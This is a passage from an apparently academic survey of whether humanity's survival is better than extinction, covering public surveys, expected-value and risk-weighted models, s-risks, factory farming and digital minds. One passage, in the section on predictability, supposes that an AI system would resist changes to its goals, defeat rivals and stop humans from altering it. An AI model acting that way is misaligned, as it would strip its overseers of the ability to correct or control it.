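In another study of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Both results suggest that people consider what extinction would prevent, and that a bleak enough future would make it seem less bad to them. The point about bleak futures is an extrapolation, because Schubert and colleagues described a utopia to participants but never a dystopia, and people might react differently to misery than to missing out on bliss.

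In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good, and between 21% and 27% thought it would be neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered in the process. Most of those who opposed extinction therefore had reasons that a sum of happiness and suffering would leave out.

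The earlier survey by Caviola and colleagues allows a rough test of the dictatorship described above, where 99% of people are mildly happy. When happiness was mild and suffering extreme, participants wanted on average at least 82% of people to be happy, which the dictatorship easily meets. In the button pilot, the median participant wanted 100 happy people for each unhappy one, and the dictatorship just misses that with 99. Neither question mentioned a ruler, a camp or the loss of freedom, all of which would probably make people judge the world more harshly.

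Public opinion about the size of the gaps looks closer to the suffering-focused view. Participants in that survey put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at a median of only 1.5 million people, so they would see little gain in going from a small paradise to an astronomical one. But their preference for smaller miserable civilisations strengthened as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites a 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, in which 14,866 people said what a future civilisation should strive for. About a third ranked minimising suffering first, making it the most popular aim. Many of them probably imagined a civilisation that continues with less suffering, so their answers do not show that they would prefer an empty future to a flawed one.

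More recent polling on AI suggests that Americans worry about both kinds of outcome. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents in a 2025 poll rated reasons against developing advanced AI and gave the most support to those involving human extinction or enfeeblement and those involving the concentration of power. Researchers could test the comparison more directly by describing a regime that never ends and how its subjects live, then asking whether it would be better for nobody to exist. They would also need to ask separately about the deaths of people alive today, since those deaths are most of what many people picture when they hear "extinction".

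## Estimating how likely the worst futures are

If people survive the next few centuries, many futures could follow, so whether their survival is worth hoping for depends on how likely each future is as well as how it ranks. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether humanity's survival is a good thing.

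Anyone who adds up happiness and weighted suffering can extend the formula V = H − kS to cover uncertainty. Multiply the happiness in each future by that future's probability, add up the results, and call the total the expected happiness, E(H). The same steps for suffering give E(S). Althaus and Gloor's condition for wanting humanity to survive then becomes

k < E(H) / E(S)

Suppose that three kinds of future are possible, all with populations spread across space. An optimist and a pessimist agree on how much happiness and suffering each would contain, but they give them different odds:

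| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Optimist's odds | Pessimist's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 1,000 | 0 | 40% | 2% |
| Mixed | 300 | 30 | 58% | 78% |
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 370 | 2% | 20% |

The optimist expects 574 units of happiness and 24.8 of suffering, a ratio of about 23. The pessimist expects 254 and 97.4, a ratio of about 2.6. If both set k at 10, survival has an expected value of +326 for the optimist and −720 for the pessimist. Both think the mixed future is the most likely, but at a k of 10 that future is worth exactly as much as an empty one, so their disagreement comes entirely from the two less likely futures. Someone with a k of 1 would want humanity to survive under either set of odds, while someone with a k of 100 would not under either.

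Working out a ratio for each future and then averaging the ratios is a mistake. The near-ideal future contains no suffering, so its ratio is infinite, and even a one-in-a-million chance of it would make the average infinite. The table leaves out futures in which everyone stays on Earth. However likely they are, they would contain too few people to change the sums much.

### How astronomical suffering could come about

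The guide to s-risks from the Center on Long-Term Risk sorts them into three types: incidental, agential and natural.

Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. A civilisation that spread through space would need vast numbers of computer programs to run its factories, do its research and manage its other programs. Researchers call such programs sentient subroutines if they can feel. Gloor points out that suffering may be linked to powerful ways of learning. If so, an AI system indifferent to suffering would use suffering programs for even a slight gain in efficiency. It might also simulate evolution in enough detail for the simulated animals to suffer as real ones did. People in control of their own future might also cause incidental suffering, by running simulations of nature for their beauty or filling virtual worlds with characters who can feel. Gloor also worries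 about near misses, in which an AI has almost the right goals but the small error proves disastrous.

Agential suffering is suffering that an agent causes deliberately. Its possible sources include malevolent rulers and threats between AI systems. An AI might also develop vengeful motives if it emerged under selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful. Few agents may ever want to cause suffering on a vast scale, but those who did could cause it efficiently because, given the same resources, a mind built to suffer would probably suffer much more than one built to do a job.

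Natural suffering happens without anyone causing it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, cite estimates that for every human there are 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, most of which die young. A future civilisation might be able to help such animals but never make it a priority. If settlers took wildlife to other planets, the Center on Long-Term Risk would call the resulting suffering incidental because people had caused it, even though the animals would starve in the same ways.

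*Digital Minds*, a research overview, explains why most of these worries concern computers. Programs are quick to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and they could run fast enough to have many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley warn that digital suffering could quickly come to far exceed other suffering.

### Factory farming as a precedent

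Factory farming is the closest historical parallel. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, slaughterhouses killed at least 10 billion land animals in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, a sevenfold rise while the human population roughly doubled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that around 80 billion farmed fish are killed each year and say that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Farmers adopted these methods to produce cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals. Surveys suggest that most people care about farm animals' welfare, though indirect questioning suggests that they care less than they say.

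The precedent shows that a technology can make most people better off and still multiply suffering among powerless beings. It also shows that past trends can be a poor guide to such outcomes. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large rise in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong.

But it is weaker evidence about the total amount of suffering. *Compassion, by the Pound*, a book on the economics of farm animal welfare, rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as bad but those of beef cattle and dairy cows as good, and other experts disagree with it about chickens raised for meat. Farming and cities have also destroyed the habitats of enormous numbers of wild animals. If most of those animals would have had bad lives, total suffering on Earth may have fallen even as factory farming grew.

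Animal farming may also decline. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect plant-based or laboratory-grown meat to become cheaper than meat from animals, and they think animal farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or stop. They concede that the evidence so far is mixed. World meat consumption per person has grown for more than fifty years, but in Germany it fell from 62.8 kg in 2011 to 59.2 kg in 2015.

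### The case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider a future in which today's mixture of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreads through space. Their model gives this future a positive value if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth as much by the first method and a thousandth as much by the second. Because there are so many insects, this choice alone can determine whether the future's value is positive or negative.

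Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what the people or AI systems in control of the future will want. Those agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about unrelated things, or want the exact opposite of what we want. They think the last possibility is by far the least likely, because there are countless ways for values to differ from ours and very few ways for them to be exactly reversed. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would have nothing against people being happy. Most people today would also rather others were happy than miserable if they didn't have to give anything up for it.

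This matters because minds designed to be happy could produce far more happiness than other minds produce by accident. Suppose that, for the same resources, a mind built for bliss or torment feels a thousand times as much as a mind built for work. A civilisation spends 1% of its resources on blissful minds, 0.025% on tormented ones, and the rest on workers who suffer mildly because nobody cares about them. Every 100 units of resources then produce 1,000 units of happiness, 25 units of suffering among the tormented and about 99 among the workers. There is about eight times as much happiness as suffering, even though the workers have bad lives.

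Optimists therefore don't have to believe that most futures are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that good futures would contain more value than bad ones would contain disvalue, because agents in good futures would aim at value, while agents in bad futures would mostly not aim at suffering. They conclude that the expected value of space colonisation is negative only on views that focus quite strongly on suffering, and positive on most others, though not an overwhelming majority.

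The weak point in this estimate is the small share of resources assumed to go to happiness. If the civilisation above cut its spending on both blissful and tormented minds to a hundredth of its earlier level, the ratio of happiness to suffering would fall from about 8 to about 0.1, and even a classical utilitarian would prefer an empty future. No one has good evidence about whether the share spent on happiness will be 1%, 0.01% or zero.

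Some optimists add that our descendants will understand more than we do and can decide against colonising space if it looks harmful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is small, because descendants wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have colonised space fairly humanely anyway, and indifferent or cruel ones wouldn't stop. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option of stopping adds only 0.07.

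### The case for pessimism

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz from a suffering-focused point of view. He grants that reflective descendants would probably make better moral decisions than we do, but argues that well-meaning agents could still produce a terrible future. Evolution and culture favour beings who want to survive and multiply, so future agents may value more life for its own sake and accept the suffering that comes with it. Values that spread easily may also displace values that are good for the beings who hold them.

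DiGiovanni also argues that bad things are simpler to produce than good ones. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, like that of the lowest castes in *Brave New World*, with a world of nothing but intense pain. The first may be good, but not very good, while the second is very bad. Anyone who thinks a good future needs love, knowledge, freedom and much else will value machine-made bliss less than in the example above. If equally intense pain is ten times as bad as that bliss is good, the ratio drops from 8 to 0.8. This is a claim about values that has the same effect as raising k, not a reason to expect more suffering.

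Gloor gives two reasons that do concern the odds. One is that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 23%. But the routes are probably not independent. If the same indifference caused all five, so that they happened together or not at all, the chance would be only 5%. Counting routes also doesn't measure how much suffering each would involve or how much happiness would come with it.

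The other is that the worst events in history account for a very large share of the harm. Gloor suggests that wars, famines and epidemics may follow a power law, in which larger catastrophes are rarer, but not by enough to make the largest ones unimportant. If a catastrophe ten times as large is five times as rare, for example, then one a thousand times as large is 125 times as rare but adds eight times as much to the expected harm. If catastrophes follow this pattern, the absence of a third world war so far is little reassurance, because most of the expected harm comes from events too rare to have happened yet.

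Gloor calls the power law a tentative model, and we may learn little about AI systems in space from records of wars on one planet. The good futures may also have a long tail. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that a minority of extremely good futures would outweigh the rest depends on such a tail.

The best argument for pessimism is that suffering has usually come from indifference. Even if friendly agents vastly outnumber cruel ones, indifferent agents may control more resources than either group. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that indifference causes most suffering today, but reply that even a little concern could prevent much of it in the future, because a civilisation could probably avoid most of the suffering among its digital workers and keep most of their productivity. That is plausible for digital minds, which might only need to be designed differently, but a hen needs space and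 time, which cost money. DiGiovanni answers that powerful people have often treated powerless beings badly even for a mild convenience. Factory farming supports his point, since many people who say they care about animals still won't pay much more for meat.

### Gloor's guess of forty to one

Gloor guesses that a nearly ideal astronomical future, with some suffering but almost as much happiness as possible, is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness.

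Gloor thinks that futures as bad as his example of astronomical suffering are also very rare, and that most futures with a lot of suffering would contain some happiness too, so his odds of 40 to 1 are not the odds that the future will be hellish. If the odds are right and cover every possible future, a near-ideal future has a probability of about 2.4%. Suppose it scores 1,000 for happiness and nothing for suffering. If the other futures average 50 units of each, the overall ratio of happiness to suffering is 1.5. If they average 300 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, it is nearly 11. Someone with a k of 5 could therefore accept Gloor's guess and judge the future either better or worse than extinction.

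The figure of 40 has little support. Gloor's estimate was closer to 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. His reasons for pessimism are that far more kinds of future fall short of the ideal than reach it, that competition is hard to overcome, and that humans have a poor record of foresight. The number of ways to fail is weak evidence about the odds of failure, because people try to steer towards good outcomes.

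He might raise his estimate of the chance of some kind of utopia, given space colonisation, to about 10% if, for example, countries ended poverty through redistribution without serious side effects, reached a major agreement on climate change or AI, or outlawed factory farming, especially for moral reasons. Anyone can check for these signs, which would show whether societies can act together against their immediate interests.

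### What would happen without people

Human extinction might not leave the empty future that the comparison has assumed so far. If human-made AI didn't replace us, another species on Earth might evolve a technological civilisation over the next few hundred million years, or aliens might settle the region of space that humans would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that these civilisations would probably share fewer of our values, so someone who expects human colonisation to be bad should usually expect theirs to be worse, and therefore has a reason to want humanity to survive.

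DiGiovanni shows that a pessimist should prefer human survival only if x is greater than 1/p, where p is the chance that others colonise space once humans are gone and x is how many times as bad as ours their colonisation would be. He reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz put p at 30%, so the others' colonisation would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. It would have to be worse still if they arrived millions or billions of years later, because they could then reach less of the universe. Human history is the only evidence about how such civilisations behave, and it includes both growing concern for strangers and animals and the genocides of the last two centuries.

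Survivors might also relieve suffering that already exists. In one rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose a 20% chance that the universe is full of beings we should care about, in which case future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing harm to them. They also guess that these agents will spend 40 times as much on goals that match our considered values as on goals directly opposed to them. This figure is unrelated to Gloor's. About 5% of resources (20% × 25% × 39/40) would then reduce suffering, while 2.5% (1/40) would create it.

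DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 10 to 1 is the most anyone can justify. At that ratio, the shares become 4.5% and 10%, and survivors create more suffering than they prevent. The break-even point is about 20 to 1, so the result depends on a number that both sides are guessing. The calculation also counts only suffering that agents cause on purpose as new suffering. This favours optimism because it leaves out the incidental suffering of digital workers and simulated animals.

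DiGiovanni regards wild animal suffering on Earth as one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, because no other species could end it. But he doubts that people would do so, given how strongly environmentalists and even many vegans oppose interfering with nature. He also considers a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, real or simulated, across a million Earth-sized planets. The expected suffering would equal that of a whole Earth, enough to cancel the benefit of ending wild animal suffering here. A one-in-a-million chance of rescuing animals on a million inhabited planets would offset this, so the answer depends on which of the two is more likely.

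### Whether digital minds can suffer

Many of the largest futures, good and bad, assume that computers can feel. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about this in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked people to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answers were:

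| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |

Participants who thought digital minds possible mostly argued that experience depends on how a brain functions, which a computer could copy. A common argument uses a thought experiment in which a brain's cells are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work. If experience required biology, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while the person went on thinking and talking as before. Sceptics answered that experience may need more than the right computation, such as a living body or some other property that computers lack.

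Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already take digital minds seriously. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among AI experts and digital minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, also from 2025, found that the median AI researcher and the median member of the US public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

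These forecasts need adjusting before anyone uses them in the test, because the test concerns futures in which humanity survives. Participants' most common reason for doubting that digital minds would arrive was that a catastrophe might happen first. Someone who gives a 73% chance that digital minds will ever exist, and a 15% chance that a catastrophe will rule them out, must give them an 86% chance if no such catastrophe happens.

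The survey also asked about the welfare of digital minds, assuming that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. Participants disagreed on whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. Optimists expected designers to aim for well-being, or digital minds to improve themselves. Pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Most participants thought the public would greatly underestimate how much digital minds could feel, which would make neglect more likely.

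Doubt about whether digital minds can feel has less effect on the test than one might expect. If they can't, much of the worst suffering disappears from the forecast, but so do the blissful minds that optimists expect. Suppose that digital minds would have 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering if they can feel, and that biological life adds 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering either way. Lowering the chance that digital minds can feel from 90% to 10% reduces the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering only from 2.99 to 2.91. The stakes fall to about a ninth, but the answer changes only if k lies between those two ratios.

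The ratio would change more if only some kinds of digital mind could feel. If only elaborate minds can, simple subroutines would add no suffering, while minds designed for happiness would still add happiness. If very simple programs can suffer, the pessimists' case gets stronger. The survey doesn't address this question because it excluded minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human.

### Whether anyone can predict such effects

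A more general objection is that nobody can know how today's actions will affect suffering millions of years from now. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. A law that makes one country kinder to animals might spread, provoke a backlash or be forgotten, and each result would have further effects that nobody can trace. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that we are extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and much longer elsewhere. People in earlier centuries who tried this would probably have gone wrong, perhaps by ignoring animals or not knowing there were other planets to settle.

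The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that persistent states, such as an entrenched dystopia, may differ in how likely they are to lead to astronomical suffering. Someone who can influence which state the world enters needs to foresee only the next few decades, because the effect lasts as long as the state does.

Advanced AI could produce such a state soon. An AI system with a goal has a reason to keep that goal from being changed, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve it. If one system became powerful enough to defeat its rivals and stop humans from altering its goals, those goals could shape the future for as long as the system lasted. The Center on Long-Term Risk cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059. That date now looks late, so the reply is more urgent, but there is less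 time to work out which goals are dangerous.

An example shows how much the reply achieves. Suppose that two lasting orders are equally likely, and that astronomical suffering has a 10% chance under one and a 2% chance under the other. The overall chance is 6%. Making the more dangerous order one percentage point less likely cuts this to 5.92%, a reduction of 0.08 points. Someone who tries to do this but is wrong about which order is more dangerous raises the overall chance by the same amount. If they are 60% sure which one is more dangerous, the expected reduction is only 0.016 points.

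Lasting states therefore reduce the number of events we have to predict, but we still have to tell the safer state from the more dangerous one. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that this could be very hard, and that the world might drift gradually towards a bad state, with no single moment at which to prevent it. It also suggests putting later generations, who will know more about the dangers, in a better position to act, for example by promoting norms against risking immense suffering. That would help only if people who care about suffering still have some influence when the danger becomes clear.

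## Deciding how cautious to be about the worst case

Two people can agree on how likely and how good each future is, and still disagree about whether survival is a good bet, because one is more cautious. A cautious person who weighs happiness and suffering equally (k = 1) can therefore favour the same policies as someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness.

The philosopher Pettigrew (2022) models this in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* for longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. He intends the argument as a challenge to the assumption that anyone who wants the best outcome must choose whatever has the highest expected value, not as a recommendation of extinction. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and hopes readers will neither redirect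 their donations nor abandon effective altruism.

### Pettigrew's four futures

One unit of value in the model is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. Ten billion people living like that for a billion years would produce 10¹⁹ units. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so a future in which the same number of people live in misery for the same length of time is worth −10¹⁹ units.

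| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people live superbly for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | A long, middling future or a shorter, happier one | 10¹¹ | Almost 99% |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people suffer for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

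A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund makes early extinction slightly less likely. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, makes it more likely by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

Without a donation, the long happy future contributes 100 trillion units to the expected value, the long miserable one subtracts a trillion and the mediocre one adds about 0.1 trillion, for a total of 99.1 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes each of these futures about 0.001% more likely, which adds about a billion units. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which adds about seven thousand years of life. By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is by far the best option, and the Quiet End Foundation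 does about a billion units of harm.

The paper gives the size of the shift as "one in ten thousand" in words but 1 in 100,000 in figures. The paper's gain of a billion units follows from 1 in 100,000, whereas "one in ten thousand" would imply ten billion.

### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Pettigrew's example of reasonable caution is a birdwatcher named Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but choosing the first seems sensible.

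*Risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, allows for this. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. The score starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability p of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected value the weight is simply p. A cautious person uses something smaller, such as p raised to a power a greater than 1:

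Score = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …, with r(p) = pᵃ

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ is the value of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. When a is 1.5, the risky reserve scores 0 + 0.5¹·⁵ × 100, or about 35, so Sheila would prefer a guaranteed 36 species to the gamble.

The same caution reverses the ranking of the two charities. The table shows how much weight the extreme futures receive at different exponents, and how much the donation to prevent extinction changes the score.

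| Exponent a | Certain species worth as much as Sheila's gamble | Weight of long happy future, per 10 million | Weight of long miserable future, per 10 million | Effect of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 1 | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 44 | 10 | 1.2 | +110 million |
| 1.4 | 38 | 1 | 1.4 | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 35 | 0.32 | 1.5 | −8.9 million |
| 2 | 25 | 0.001 | 2 | −18 million |

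At an exponent of 1.4, the donation's effects on the two extreme futures cancel out, so the result depends on the mediocre future, which favours preventing extinction. This result reverses at about 1.41. Pettigrew uses 1.5, which ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last.

Without any caution, k would have to exceed about 100 to have the same effect, because the model contains roughly a hundred times as much expected happiness as expected suffering. The effects of the two attitudes also combine, so with k at 10, an exponent of 1.2 is enough to reverse the verdict. A birdwatcher with that exponent would hardly seem cautious.

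### What the reversal depends on

Pettigrew tests the result by changing his assumptions. At exponents of 1.5 and above, it holds for any probability of extinction and for larger or smaller effects from the donation. It is less secure if art, science and similar achievements add value to the long happy future without an equal loss in the miserable one. At an exponent of 1.5, the result reverses if these achievements make the happy future about 2.9 times as valuable, although Pettigrew puts the figure at 2.5. At 1.6, they would have to make it nine times as valuable.

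The result is much more sensitive to the value of the mediocre future. If that future lasts a billion years with ten billion people, a value of 10¹¹ means that an average year of life in it is worth a hundred-millionth of a year in the long happy future. Multiplying this figure by seven would make preventing extinction the better choice again at an exponent of 1.5. Someone who thinks a mediocre year is worth even a thousandth of a happy one would value the mediocre future at 10¹⁶, and no reasonable degree of caution would then favour extinction. If a mediocre year is instead as bad as a thousandth of a happy year is good, expected value alone favours the Quiet End Foundation. Caution makes the most likely future more important, so a cautious person should examine the value they give the mediocre future before worrying about the extremes.

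Estimates of how likely the worst futures are vary enormously, and they matter at least as much to this argument as anyone's attitude to risk. If the probability of the long miserable future were 1 in 100 million, the exponent would have to be about 1.94 to reverse the verdict. At 1 in a billion, even extreme caution would not reverse it.

### Whose caution counts

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew suggests that it may apply to everyone, because people should take account of the attitudes to risk of those their choices affect. He imagines eight roped climbers on a dangerous slope. The leader can't consult the others, but knows that three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury for the summit. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though the other five would go on.

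Buchak had proposed a stricter rule. If we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. She suggests it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. That limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, at which Sheila would accept 17 species for certain instead of her gamble. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak applies this reasoning to future generations and argues that climate policy should put more weight on worse consequences while still giving some to better ones.

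Pettigrew thinks Buchak's rule gives the most cautious person too much power, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people would refuse the risk. He would instead combine everyone's attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Because most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, the combined attitude may be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

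In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) instead think the leader in the climbing case should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also handles cases that are difficult for Pettigrew's. A surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash also seems fine, though the friend might prefer the cash. Pettigrew can allow this only by limiting his principle to choices that could cause harm.

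Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, asks what respecting people's caution would require. In his example, someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and Afryea and Beom-seok will receive money under one of two plans:

| Ticket drawn | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |
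| 90–99 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Suppose that both have an exponent of 2, and that $5 million is worth twice as much to either of them as $1 million. Afryea prefers the second plan because it guarantees her $1 million. Beom-seok also prefers it, because a 10% chance of $5 million is better for him than an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay the same two amounts, though who gets which may differ. Someone who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the plans, however cautious they are.

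Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes favours the second plan, so it can't be the basis for Pettigrew's method, which adds up everyone's welfare before applying caution. Pettigrew defends his principle in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our degree of caution to the people affected, not the choice itself. But if Afryea and Beom-seok both asked why they hadn't got the plan they wanted, it would be a poor answer to say that we had used their own degree of caution in a calculation that rated the two plans equally.

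### When the choice affects who exists

Mogensen's alternative is to work out how good each option is for each person, given how cautious that person is, and then combine the results. This method doesn't work for the long-term future, because nearly everything we do affects who will be born. Someone who exists in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate how good the whole gamble is for them. Mogensen finds it as hard to believe that nonexistent people have a level of welfare as that they have a height, though some philosophers give them a welfare of zero.

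Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that Pettigrew's approach also has trouble here, with the example of a person deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an equal chance of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the attitude to risk of the child who is born, because the cautious child would have reason to prefer that the parent had waited, and the risk-loving child that the parent had taken the gamble.

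One solution is to judge each option only by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist under it. But suppose a parent will have a child either in a quiet suburb, where children grow up cautious, or in a city centre, where they grow up adventurous. The chance of things going well is the same in both places, and life in the suburb would be slightly better whether things went well or badly. The solution could still favour the city, because an adventurous child would mind the risk less.

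Pettigrew claims only that we should reject a gamble if every possible population would reject it. That avoids these puzzles when everyone is equally cautious, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be cautious, and the puzzles return if some are more cautious than others. These objections are serious for the claim that everyone should act as a cautious person would, but they don't affect a donor who is cautious herself.

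### Why caution need not favour extinction

Such a donor still has other ways to reduce the risk of a long miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. Two projects might reduce the chance of the long miserable future equally, while one makes extinction more likely and the other makes the mediocre and happy futures more likely. The second is better at any level of caution. Pettigrew's own tests support this. When he lets both charities also improve the odds of good futures relative to bad ones, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes its rival at an exponent of 1.5, though not at higher ones.

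The painless end that the Quiet End Foundation offers may not be possible. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that it would need everyone to take part and no accidents. Realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as building weapons for a future great-power war, could leave survivors in a worse world and so make a long, miserable future more likely. Even if extinction would be better than such a future, that doesn't settle whether anyone could be justified in trying to bring it about.

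Caution also differs from concern about suffering. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets, ours and another. There is a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from developing there. There is a 50% chance that it can.

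Someone with an exponent of 2 would prefer dying out now, which scores −2, to waiting, which scores −15.5, even though waiting might stop a gamble that this person considers unacceptable. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are extinct, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Someone with no special caution and a k of 3 would wait, because leaving the other planet alone has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20 and waiting halves the loss to −10. A person who wants to prevent suffering therefore has a reason to keep humanity around to help elsewhere, but a cautious person may not.

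### Risking agony for someone else's benefit

A separate argument for avoiding the worst case relies on consent and doesn't require choosing an exponent. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) argues that it is especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for a pure benefit to somebody else, meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad.

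If a badly injured stranger will be in chronic pain unless treated quickly, it seems right to drive them to the hospital faster than usual, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk. Taking the same risk just to make someone's pleasure more intense seems wrong. Many of the things people call fun also relieve boredom or frustration, so they are not pure benefits in Knutsson's sense, and the argument doesn't imply that every drive to a concert is wrong.

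He thinks filling space with happy beings would be a clear case. It could expose future beings to worse suffering than anyone can experience today, and they can't consent. Because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different people, the victims of the terrible one would have borne the risk for the sake of people who never existed. Knutsson makes a similar point about preventing extinction partly for our own benefit, if doing so endangers later generations.

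Knutsson would allow imposing a risk of terrible suffering on someone only with a strong justification, and he thinks that greater benefits to others are not enough on their own. He doesn't say how strong the justification must be, but some threshold is necessary, since every parent exposes a child to that risk without the child's consent.

Preventing extinction would also save the people alive at the time, which is not a pure benefit. Knutsson counts their deaths as personal disasters that deserve the same concern as other involuntary deaths. His argument is therefore strongest against creating vast new populations for the sake of their happiness. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it. Preventing great wars could meet that condition.

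### Whether a tiny chance of torture overrides everything

People who hold a lexical threshold view think that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. They still need a theory of caution to decide what to do when torture is possible but not certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that all three natural answers fail.

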